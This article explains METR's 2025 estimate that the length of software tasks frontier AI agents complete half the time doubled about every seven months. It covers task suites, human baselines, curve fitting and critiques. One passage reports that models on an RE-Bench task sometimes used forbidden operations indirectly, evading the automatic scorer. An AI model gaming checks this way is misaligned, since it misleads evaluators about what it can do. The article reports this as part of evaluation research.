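# The seven-month doubling estimate for AI agent time horizons, 2019 to 2025

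## What was estimated: task length, time horizon and doubling time

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, that tests how well advanced AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started it in 2022 as the evaluation arm of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and it became independent in December 2023. It has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Many AI developers have promised to tie their safeguards to what their models can do, and keeping that promise requires measuring those capabilities.

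On 19 March 2025 METR published an estimate of how fast AI systems were improving at software work. It measured a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. The length of the tasks that the best AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from about two seconds to about an hour.

The estimate appeared in a short METR announcement and a full paper, both titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. For the paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, timed people on most of them, and ran AI models released between 2019 and early 2025 on the same tasks. Their revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), adds a newer OpenAI model, o3. Its numbers differ slightly from those of the original, so it matters which version a quoted figure comes from.

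### Why measure length

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems on which a model earns a percentage score. Kwa and colleagues complained that these problems are often artificial. They also objected that some benchmark makers, including those of Humanity's Last Exam, keep only the questions that the best models of the day get wrong, which biases any comparison with people. The most serious complaint is that benchmarks saturate. Once models score near the top, the benchmark can no longer measure improvement, and researchers move on to a harder one.

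That makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, and it prevents measuring a trend over six years. For example, OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, in late 2024. GPT-2 would score zero on a test hard enough to challenge o1, and o1 would get close to full marks on a test easy enough for GPT-2 to score on. Neither result would show how far apart the two models are. Combining several benchmarks does not help much, because a ten-point gain on one does not represent the same improvement as a ten-point gain on another.

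METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, which puts tasks of a second or two on the same scale as tasks of many hours. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes about 3 seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes when the programmer has to infer the rules from examples. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours, which is near the top of the range.

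Human completion time is used here as the measure of task length because it tracked AI success in METR's tests. The models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people less than 4 minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about 4 hours. METR's explanation was that AI systems had more trouble stringing many steps together than completing any single step. Human time is not a general guide to how difficult a task is for a machine, since a pocket calculator can instantly multiply two ten-digit numbers that would take a person several minutes by hand.

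This would also explain a contrast that puzzled people at the time. Models were beating experts on exam questions, most of which are short, but could not complete a substantial project or even reliably do the work of a remote assistant.

### Earlier versions of the idea

METR's paper names three predecessors for its comparison with human time. The earliest is only loosely related. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) addressed a question about hardware. His colleague Cotra (2020) built on his answer in the *Draft report on AI timelines* to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with as much effect on the world as the industrial revolution.

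In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Cotra explained how the two reports fit together. Carlsmith's central estimate was that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would have to be about ten times larger than this implied, then worked out the cost of training it. Task length affects her forecast through that cost, because learning to do long tasks takes much more computation in training.

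The version closest to METR's is in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023), which treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a sliding scale rather than the single threshold it is often taken to be. It defines a "t-AGI" as a system that can outperform most experts at most mental tasks when the experts get only time t for each task. A 1-second AGI would recognize objects in pictures. A 1-hour AGI would write short articles and diagnose patients, and a 1-month AGI would found a startup or write a new operating system.

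In May 2023, Ngo thought that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, were nearly 1-minute AGIs, and were a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. When asked in the comments for a rate, he suggested that the time horizon would increase tenfold every year and a half, but called this answer "very haphazard". His rate implies a doubling about every five and a half months, close to the seven months METR later measured.

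But a system on Ngo's scale has to beat most experts at most kinds of thinking, while one on METR's has to reach a passing score on software and research tasks half the time. So a model could have a one-hour time horizon in METR's sense and still fall well short of being a 1-hour AGI.

One commenter on Ngo's post raised an objection that also applies to METR's measure. Summarizing a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but the commenter expected AI to manage the summary soon and thought the design work was beyond any language model. If so, tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI.

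METR's definition of a task answers part of this objection. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the institute updates as it measures new models, defines a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. A clear example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. Reading a very long book looks more like the mathematics problems, because many readers could divide it among themselves. The definition does not answer the rest of the objection, and tasks of equal length do vary widely in how difficult they are for models.

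### What a time horizon is

A language model on its own only produces text. To fix a bug, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs commands for it and returns the results. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. With METR's basic scaffold, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. The trend concerns frontier models, which are those among the most capable at the time of their release.

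Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model METR fits a curve that gives a predicted success rate at every task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that predicted rate is one half, with length always meaning skilled human working time. The 80% time horizon is the same measure at a success rate of four in five, and it is a good deal shorter. In the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15. (The paper's abstract has "around 50 minutes" for the first of these. The 59 comes from the main text.)

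A model that succeeds "half the time" on tasks near its horizon can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every attempt at about a third of them and failed in every attempt at another third. On the rest, its results varied between attempts.

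The hour in "a one-hour time horizon" is the time a person would take to do a task, used as a measure of the task's difficulty. It is not the length of time an AI system can work unattended. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent with a one-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person an hour in ten minutes. An agent that runs all night but fails at everything that would take a person more than five minutes has a very short horizon.

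In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, one of the paper's main authors defined the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that AI can replace with a 50% success rate (METR, 2026).

The person in question is a skilled professional who has never seen the project before. METR suggests thinking of a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the code could be much quicker, so a task rated at one hour on METR's scale may take an experienced employee much less than an hour.

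### Doubling time

The doubling time is the number of days in which the time horizon doubles. Suppose the horizon of the best models starts at h₀ and doubles every D days. After t days it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/D.

The second equation describes a straight line with slope 1/D, which is why METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale. On that scale every doubling has the same height, so the step from 2 seconds to 4 is as tall as the step from half an hour to an hour. Steady doubling therefore appears as a straight line, which bends if the pace changes. On an ordinary scale that reached 59 minutes, everything under a minute would sit in the bottom 2% of the chart, and the models of 2019 and 2020 would be hard to tell from zero.

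Because the horizons are plotted on a logarithmic scale, if METR had made every horizon too long by the same factor, the line would be too high but its slope would be correct. METR relied on this when it said that even a tenfold error in the horizons would change its forecast dates by only about two years. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. An error that grew with the length of the task would change the slope.

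The first and last models in the original series are enough to roughly reproduce the seven-month figure. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of GPT-2, released in February 2019, at 2 seconds and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 59 minutes, or 3,540 seconds. That is a 1,770-fold increase, or about 10.8 doublings. The two releases are about 2,200 days apart, so the average doubling took roughly 204 days, a little under seven months.

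This calculation depends on only two points, and the first, GPT-2's horizon, is uncertain. According to the January 2026 note, it does not matter much whether that horizon was half a second or 3 seconds, since the slope would be "pretty similar" either way. Half a second gives a doubling time of about 172 days, and 3 seconds gives about 216. These are roughly six and seven months, so the note's claim broadly holds.

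The bigger weakness is that the calculation uses only two points and ignores what happened between them. It would give the same 204 days whether the horizon had doubled at regular intervals or had stayed flat for five years and then risen sharply. METR's published figure comes from a line fitted to the horizons of all the frontier models it measured, which gave 212 days in the original paper.

A seven-month doubling time is about 1.7 doublings a year. Cotra (2026), writing after joining METR, described it as a little less than two in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In its announcement, METR was fairly confident only that the overall trend was between one and four doublings a year, or a doubling time of three to twelve months. The seven-month figure describes 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was about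 4.3 months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

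## How the human times were measured

Errors in the human times cause errors in the time horizons. Getting every human time wrong by the same factor would not change the doubling time, but errors that affect long tasks differently from short ones could.

### Three sets of tasks

Of Kwa and colleagues' 170 tasks, 97 come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Each has written instructions, usually some starting files, and a program that scores the result. The one-minute Wikipedia lookup is among the shortest, and the longest is rated at about 30 hours. The set also includes the 56-minute data conversion and the eight-hour job of writing graphics-chip code (CUDA kernels). METR wanted realistic work that someone with a few years' experience could do, so it did not try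 to make the tasks as hard as possible.

Many HCAST tasks are variations on one another, such as making a 3×3 crossword and making a 5×5 crossword. METR sorted the 97 tasks into 46 families and gave each task in a large family less weight, since an agent that can make one crossword can probably make another.

RE-Bench adds seven machine learning research problems, all rated at eight hours. One is to make a language model's training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. Another is to build a model that predicts text without using division or exponentiation. These problems have no natural end, so a person keeps improving the score until the time runs out.

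Neither set contains tasks much shorter than a minute, and GPT-3 failed every task in both. A model that fails every task has no measurable horizon, so METR's first attempts at a trend could start only with GPT-4, in 2023. These early trends were close to useless for forecasting. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR researcher said that extending the line on one early chart by 12 months gave a 95% interval for the horizon of 30 minutes to 2 years.

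METR therefore wrote SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), a set of 66 single-step tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. One task, which takes 3 seconds, is to pick out the shell script. Another asks which of four files, one of them named credentials.txt, is most likely to contain a password. The rest involve sending an alert to the right team, deciding how to handle a request, filling in one word of code, or doing simple arithmetic. According to Kwa and colleagues, GPT-2 got 40% of SWAA right and GPT-3 got 65%, which was enough to plot both models on the chart.

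SWAA's creators finished writing the tasks before running any model on them, so that the results could not influence their choices. They began with 71 tasks and dropped five that more than one human tester had failed. METR still rated SWAA below some easy benchmarks from outside software in its January 2026 note on limitations, and one of the paper's authors has said that Claude wrote many of the tasks.

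METR also had very few tasks between 15 seconds and 4 minutes long, because SWAA concentrates on tasks of 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes. GPT-3.5 solved 95% of SWAA and 1% of HCAST, so its horizon must lie somewhere in this range, but it is hard to locate precisely. This makes the middle of the trend less precise than its later part, but has little effect on the overall slope.

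### Timing people

METR calls a timed human attempt a baseline and the person who makes it a baseliner. The paper uses just over 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. Of these, 558 were attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 of them succeeded. The other 249 were attempts at SWAA tasks, with 236 successes. Almost all the hours went into the longer tasks, at an average of about four and a half hours per attempt. (Elsewhere in the paper the 286 successes come out of about 460 attempts. The success rate was therefore about a half or about three-fifths, depending on which attempts one includes.)

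For HCAST and RE-Bench, the baseliners were outside contractors who worked professionally in software, machine learning or security. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked on the same software platform as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating, and threw out HCAST attempts in which the baseliner had used forbidden AI tools. It paid for up to eight hours on a task, with one bonus for completing it and another for being faster than other baseliners. Baselining cost more than $150,000, which one author gave as a reason for having so few tasks.

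For RE-Bench, METR fixed the length of every task at eight hours instead of basing it on how long people took. It told the baseliners to get the best score they could in that time, and used the average score of those who had worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark. These baseliners could use AI tools. If that raised their scores, the pass mark is somewhat too high for the agents.

METR's own staff were the baseliners for SWAA. METR's usual set-up adds a few seconds to tens of seconds to each recorded time. This hardly matters on a one-hour task but would be longer than a two-second task itself, so the staff used a purpose-built web page instead. Its clock started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they answered. METR collected four attempts at each multiple-choice task and three at each fill-in-the-blank task.

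### From attempts to a task length

An HCAST task gets its length from the geometric mean of the successful attempts. With n successful times t₁ to tₙ, the length is

t = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours, and a fourth gives up after 6. The calculation excludes the fourth person's time and takes the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which gives a task length of 2 hours. The ordinary average of the three times would be 2 hours 20 minutes.

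METR chose the geometric mean because people take twice the typical time about as often as they take half of it, and in a geometric mean the two cancel out. It also predicted the models' success better than the ordinary average did. According to METR, the ordinary average would make task lengths about 25% greater. If the increase were the same for short and long tasks, every horizon would rise by about a third of a doubling and the doubling time would not change.

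The human times are noisy. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Averaging three successful attempts should reduce that factor to about 1.8. But the 83 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks that people were timed on had only 286 successful attempts in total, an average of fewer than four per task.

Random errors like these make individual lengths unreliable but have little effect on the trend, because some tasks come out too long and others too short. When Kwa and colleagues multiplied every length by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of human times, their results barely changed. They also used only the fastest successful time for each task, and then only the slowest, and reported that their results largely held up, although they ran these checks on a slightly earlier version of the data. The March 2026 correction for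 noise likewise had little effect on the 50% horizon of any model before Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured in December 2025. Noise is therefore a poor reason to doubt the seven-month figure compared with errors that all run in the same direction.

### Who the clock was on

The baseliners were new to each problem, which lengthens the time ratings. On a few issues in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, though HCAST tasks require less background knowledge than those issues. The baseliners were also probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the ratings. Neither effect changes the doubling time if it alters the ratings of short and long tasks by the same factor.

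METR staff timed the shortest tasks, the SWAA set, and contractors timed the rest. If the staff were unusually quick, the SWAA times are too short, which makes GPT-2's estimated horizon too low and the trend too steep. The effect is limited because the slope does not depend much on GPT-2's exact horizon.

Time spent reading instructions inflates the measured length of short tasks proportionally more than that of long ones. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port. If that share is about the same for tasks of every length, it affects all horizons by about the same proportion. Reading the instructions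 takes closer to a fixed amount of time. Five minutes of reading doubles the length of a five-minute task but adds only 1% to an eight-hour one. SWAA's timings exclude the general instructions.

Subtracting reading time would most affect the models of 2023 and early 2024, whose horizons were in the range where reading takes up most of the measured time. GPT-4's November 2023 version has a horizon of 8.6 minutes in the original paper. If half of that were reading, its horizon for actual work would be about 4 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes would fall by only a few. Progress between the two would then be nearly one doubling more than the 2.8 doublings METR measured. The six-year slope would change much less, because the horizons of GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at the two ends of the series, would hardly move. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that the times for short tasks "may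 be hard to interpret" because of this overhead, but they did not subtract it.

### The attempts that failed

METR's most questionable choice is leaving out failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, by an HCAST contributor, illustrates this with two imaginary tasks. One takes from 1 to 10 hours, depending on who does it, and the other from 1 to 100. METR mostly stopped attempts at eight hours, so the successful times for both tasks would be spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours, and both would be given a length of about 4 hours. If everyone had been able to finish, the estimates would have been a little under 5 hours for the first task and about 39 for the second.

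METR had two reasons for its rule. First, estimating how people's chance of success rises with time on each task would have taken far more baselines than it could collect. Second, many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI model, such as lacking the right expertise, getting bored or being interrupted. The pay scheme made this worse, because a contractor who could see that a task would take all day was better off guessing quickly, or giving up, and pursuing the bonuses on an easier one.

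These are good reasons to discount some failures as evidence of difficulty, but not all of them. Kwa and colleagues accepted that the rule biases task lengths downwards, especially for longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. METR's follow-up on other kinds of work, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), used a different rule, rating a task as longer when a smaller share of people had completed it.

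If long tasks take people longer than their ratings, the best models have longer horizons than METR reported, and the true doubling time is shorter than seven months. Suppose that tasks rated at an hour really take two, and that the ratings of the shortest tasks are right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would then be about two hours, which adds one doubling to the 10.8 since GPT-2. The doubling time calculated from those two models alone would fall from 204 days to about 187.

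Over the six-year trend, even a twofold error at one end changes the measured pace by less than a tenth. METR defends its human times in a similar way, arguing that an error that grows with task length is small compared with the roughly 10,000-fold range of task lengths. This defence works for the six-year trend but much less well over short periods. Only 3.2 doublings separate Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024 with a horizon of 6.4 minutes, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the same twofold error would add almost a third to the measured pace.

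### The baseliners' own horizon

One of METR's calculations does include the failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues treated the baseliners as if they were another model and fitted the same kind of curve to their successes and failures. The baseliners' horizon came out at about 1.5 hours, even though they could spend eight hours on a task. Taken literally, this would mean that in early 2025 the best AI model was less than seven months away from overtaking skilled professionals.

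METR did not take the human time horizon of about an hour and a half literally. It had set out to collect the times of successful attempts, and its payment scheme encouraged people to abandon the hardest tasks, so their failure rate is a poor measure of what they could have done. The figure does not affect the seven-month estimate, because no model's horizon depends on it. It does indicate how much information METR lost by using only successful attempts. On tasks of about that length, METR discarded roughly half of the attempts.

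*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, by an outside analyst, uses these data to argue against requiring a 50% success rate from AI models, since people would succeed at only about 22% of 16-hour tasks on METR's fitted curve. It proposes measuring a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model succeeds more often than the baseliners do. GPT-5's horizon is 4.5 hours by this measure, about twice its ordinary horizon. The new horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

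The objection to the fixed 50% line is fair if the aim is to say when AI matches people. But the faster rate, a doubling time of 1.9 months, depends on how steeply human success falls on long tasks. Baseliners had the most to gain by quitting those tasks, and hardly anybody attempted tasks longer than eight hours. The analyst admits that the baselines are weak and tests stronger hypothetical ones, which delay the date at which AI overtakes people at every task length from September 2026 to as late as April 2027. The 1.9-month figure measures something different from the seven-month estimate and is less reliable, so it does not count against that estimate.

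### Lengths that nobody timed

For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no successful baseline. (The paper's text gives 148 timed tasks out of 169, but its table adds up to 149 out of 170.) Somebody had completed every task at least once, often a staff member working outside the baseline rules. METR's researchers estimated the missing lengths from such informal runs and from similar tasks that had successful baselines. These estimates are rougher than timings. According to METR, 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length.

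The HCAST contributor did not trust the time estimate for their own task. No baseliner had completed the task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both the contributor and the tester earned more if the estimate was higher. The contributor vouched for the tester's honesty but thought the arrangement encouraged exaggeration. METR's data also list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

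If contractors exaggerated, the longest tasks are rated too long, which would make the trend look too steep. Noise can have the same effect, because the tasks rated longest tend to be rated that way partly through overestimation. The success-only rule has the opposite effect. METR has not directly measured which error is larger.

The contributor dropped the estimated tasks and fitted the trend again. The result barely changed, and the six-year trend still reached month-long tasks before 2030. A likely explanation is that the models of the time failed nearly all of the estimated tasks. When every model fails a task, rating it at 10 hours or 18 makes little difference to the fitted curves. The test is strong evidence that the estimates did not produce the March 2025 result, but the estimates will matter more once models begin to solve these tasks.

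The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, about half of them RE-Bench problems whose length METR had fixed by rule. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it raised the number of these long tasks to 31 (METR, 2026). The larger number makes the horizons of strong models less dependent on a few problems. But that same month METR passed on a warning from one of its researchers, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks still had no human baselines, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort how much progress seemed to speed up in 2025.

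## From agent runs to a time horizon for each model

After assigning each task a length, METR ran the models and measured how their success rate fell as tasks got longer. To get one number per model, it had to choose the software around the model, the score needed to pass each task, the weight of each task and the shape of the curve fitted to the results.

### Running the models

Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task, or roughly 1,360 attempts for a model that tried all 170. Repeated runs matter because a language model's output is partly random, so the same model can fix a bug on one attempt and miss it on the next. A few runs crashed for reasons unrelated to the model.

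On the longer tasks, most models ran in METR's basic scaffold, modular-public, which lets a model run Python code and shell commands and keeps the record of earlier steps short enough to fit in the model's context window. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 struggled to use the tools and respond to the results in this scaffold, so METR ran o1-preview in one called duet and o1 in one called triframe.

The Triframe scaffold makes the model consider several options before each step. The model writes a plan, then proposes three commands based on the plan and three made without regard to it. It scores each of the six twice, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the command with the highest average. METR developed its scaffolds on a separate set of practice tasks to avoid tuning them to the tasks it used for measurement.

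SWAA tasks need no agent, so METR used a simple prompt containing a few solved examples.

Running out of budget probably explains few of the failures. In the revised paper, Kwa and colleagues reported that the success rates of most models had clearly levelled off long before the models reached the limit on how much text they could process. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a software engineer on about $144 an hour would have charged for the same task. METR acknowledged that spending more, for example by letting a model try several times and keeping the best attempt, might have raised the scores.

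### Pass or fail

A program scores each attempt, often as 0 or 1. Some tasks have a continuous score, such as a trained model's accuracy, and METR converted these scores to a pass or fail using a threshold for each task. For HCAST tasks, the threshold is the target score that the baseliners had to reach, and for RE-Bench tasks it is the baseliners' average score.

An agent that gets most of the way to the threshold therefore scores zero. This matters most on RE-Bench, where the models of early 2025 often made progress but seldom matched the human average. When Kwa and colleagues used the continuous scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. They preferred pass-or-fail scoring because an average score of 0.5 is usually easier to reach than human-level performance on half of all attempts. They also thought continuous scoring would exaggerate the trend,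 since continuously scored tasks tend to be long.

Automatic scoring can miss cheating. One RE-Bench task forbids certain operations, and models sometimes used them indirectly, in ways the scoring program could not detect. According to Kwa and colleagues, this did not meaningfully affect the results. METR now uses software and human reviewers to search every set of runs for such exploits before it publishes a horizon. It has also reduced the number of runs per task to six.

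### The logistic curve

Before fitting a curve, METR gave each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of four therefore has a weight of 1/2, and the family has a total weight of 2. This weighting is a compromise between counting every task equally, which would give the family a weight of 4, and counting every family equally, which would give it a weight of 1. Kwa and colleagues also tried both alternatives and got much the same trend.

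The model for the probability p that an agent completes a task is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the task's length in human time, and METR estimates h and β separately for each agent. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It equals one half when its input is 0, which happens when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

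The formula is easier to interpret as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. A larger β means a sharper drop, with near-certain success below the horizon and near-certain failure above it. If β is 0, length has no effect on the odds.

Logistic regression finds the values of h and β that make the agent's observed passes and failures most probable, with a small penalty on steep slopes (regularization). Without the penalty, an agent that passed every short task and failed every long one would get an infinite β. Kwa and colleagues found that varying the strength of the penalty barely changed the trend. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in this part of its later calculations.

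METR adapted this approach from item response theory, a set of methods that test designers use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. In a standard version, the probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(b(a − d)),

where a is the person's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and b measures how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. All three have to be estimated from the answers. METR replaced d with the logarithm of human time, which it had already measured, and replaced the slope for each question with a slope for each agent.

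One advantage of METR's version is that it estimates just two numbers for each model. Item response theory would require one for each model and two for each of the 170 tasks, from the results of only about a dozen models. METR's version also estimates ability directly in units of time, and adding a new model does not change the horizons of the old ones.

The drawback is that METR has to rely on human time as a measure of difficulty. If every model failed a ten-minute task, an analysis using item response theory would rate the task as hard. METR's method still treats it as a ten-minute task, and the failures lower every model's horizon.

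### Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example

The two horizons that Kwa and colleagues reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%, are enough to recover its curve. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so

(59/15)^β = 4, which gives β = ln 4/ln(59/15) ≈ 1.01.

With β this close to 1, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). For a four-hour task, the predicted success rate is 59/(59 + 240), or about 20%. It is 94% for a four-minute task, 33% for a two-hour task and 11% for an eight-hour task.

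This slope is fairly typical. METR later gave the average β across the models in the original paper as roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, or about 0.87 in the natural logarithms used here. A model with this average slope has an 80% horizon about one-fifth as long as its 50% horizon, which matches the ratio that Kwa and colleagues reported. If β stays about the same from model to model, so does this ratio, which explains why the 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon.

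The same curve would put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 99% horizon at well under a minute. METR does not report horizons at such high success rates. It would need many more short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

The fitted curve is too high for long tasks, where real success seems to fall more steeply. The revised paper gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on RE-Bench as 4%, while the curve predicts 11% for eight-hour tasks. Part of the gap may come from the pass mark, since the baseliners on those tasks could use AI tools. But METR's announcement gave a success rate of under 10% for tasks of more than about four hours, which is also low compared with the curve.

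A likely reason is that surprising results strongly affect the fit. If the model fails a task on which the curve gives it a 99% chance of success, the fit weights that failure heavily and flattens the slope to make it less improbable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) acknowledges that results on very easy tasks have this effect, which tends to lengthen the 50% horizon and shorten the 80% one.

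METR still has a good reason to fit a curve, because it has few tasks of any given length. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 between one and four hours long. If METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon only from tasks of about an hour, a few unusually easy or hard ones could have determined the result. The curve also uses the model's results on much shorter and much longer tasks, but its estimate depends on whether the assumed shape of the curve is right.

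### How well length predicts success

The whole method depends on longer tasks being harder for models, and in METR's data they clearly were. Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all the models on each task and plotted them against the logarithm of human time. A straight line through these points has an R² of 0.83, meaning that task length accounts for 83% of the variation in average success. (The text of the revised paper says about 0.80, though its chart still has 0.83.)

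This R² is about tasks. The trend over time has a separate, higher R², which measures how closely the models' horizons follow a straight line when plotted against release date. Either R² can be high without the other being high.

The figure of 0.83 probably overstates how well length would predict one model's result on one task, because averaging over many models removes a lot of the noise. The tasks also run from about a second to 30 hours, a range of roughly 100,000 to 1, so length is bound to explain a great deal. It would explain much less among tasks of one to four hours.

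Tasks that were unusually hard for one model, given their length, tended to be hard for the others too. Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each model's success on a task was above or below what its curve predicted, and these differences had an average correlation of 0.40 between models.

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it, but a longer task can be easier for a model. In one METR experiment, an HCAST task asked for a fact from "the AR report", which was somewhere in a set of folders. People took 24 minutes, and o1 succeeded 34% of the time. METR then gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. People now took 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed.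 Without the name, it searched more broadly.

### The series

The table gives the 50% horizons behind the March 2025 estimate. The dates are those on which each developer first announced the model.

| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 5.4 minutes |
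| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 6 November 2023 | 8.6 minutes |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 25 January 2024 | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 6.4 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) | 9 April 2024 | 6.6 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 20 June 2024 | 18.2 minutes |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 22 October 2024 | 29 minutes |
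| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 59 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues did not give exact horizons for GPT-3, GPT-3.5, o1-preview or the March 2023, January 2024 and April 2024 versions of GPT-4. These values and the release dates come from METR's public data, as reproduced by *AI Doubling Rate*, a teaching page. METR has revised the data slightly since the paper appeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, for example, is now 56 minutes instead of 59. Where the paper gives horizons to two decimal places, the revised values differ by no more than about 5%.

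Growth was uneven. Between March 2023 and May 2024 the longest horizon rose from 5.4 to 9.2 minutes, less than one doubling in 14 months. Over the next nine and a half months it rose to 59 minutes, or 2.7 doublings. Two later versions of GPT-4 had shorter horizons than the November 2023 version, though gaps of a few minutes between individual models are well within the measurement error.

### What changed in the failures

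To find out what had improved, METR's researchers sampled 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and sorted them by cause. The clearest change was that GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1 failed that way only twice. Even with so few runs, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling.

Giving up too early rose from 8 of GPT-4's failures to 16 of o1's. In these runs, the agents submitted a nonsensical answer, or one they had not checked, often before looking at all the files they needed. The other causes changed little. Bad plans or poor choices of tool caused 4 of GPT-4's failures and 6 of o1's. Errors in reasoning or mental arithmetic caused 6 of GPT-4's and 7 of o1's. One failed run by each model fitted no category.

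The two samples are not quite comparable. Since o1 solved more tasks, its failures were on harder tasks, which may be why it gave up more often. It also ran in triframe, which has the model propose six commands and compare them before acting, while GPT-4 ran in the basic scaffold, so some of the decline in repetition could be due to the scaffold.

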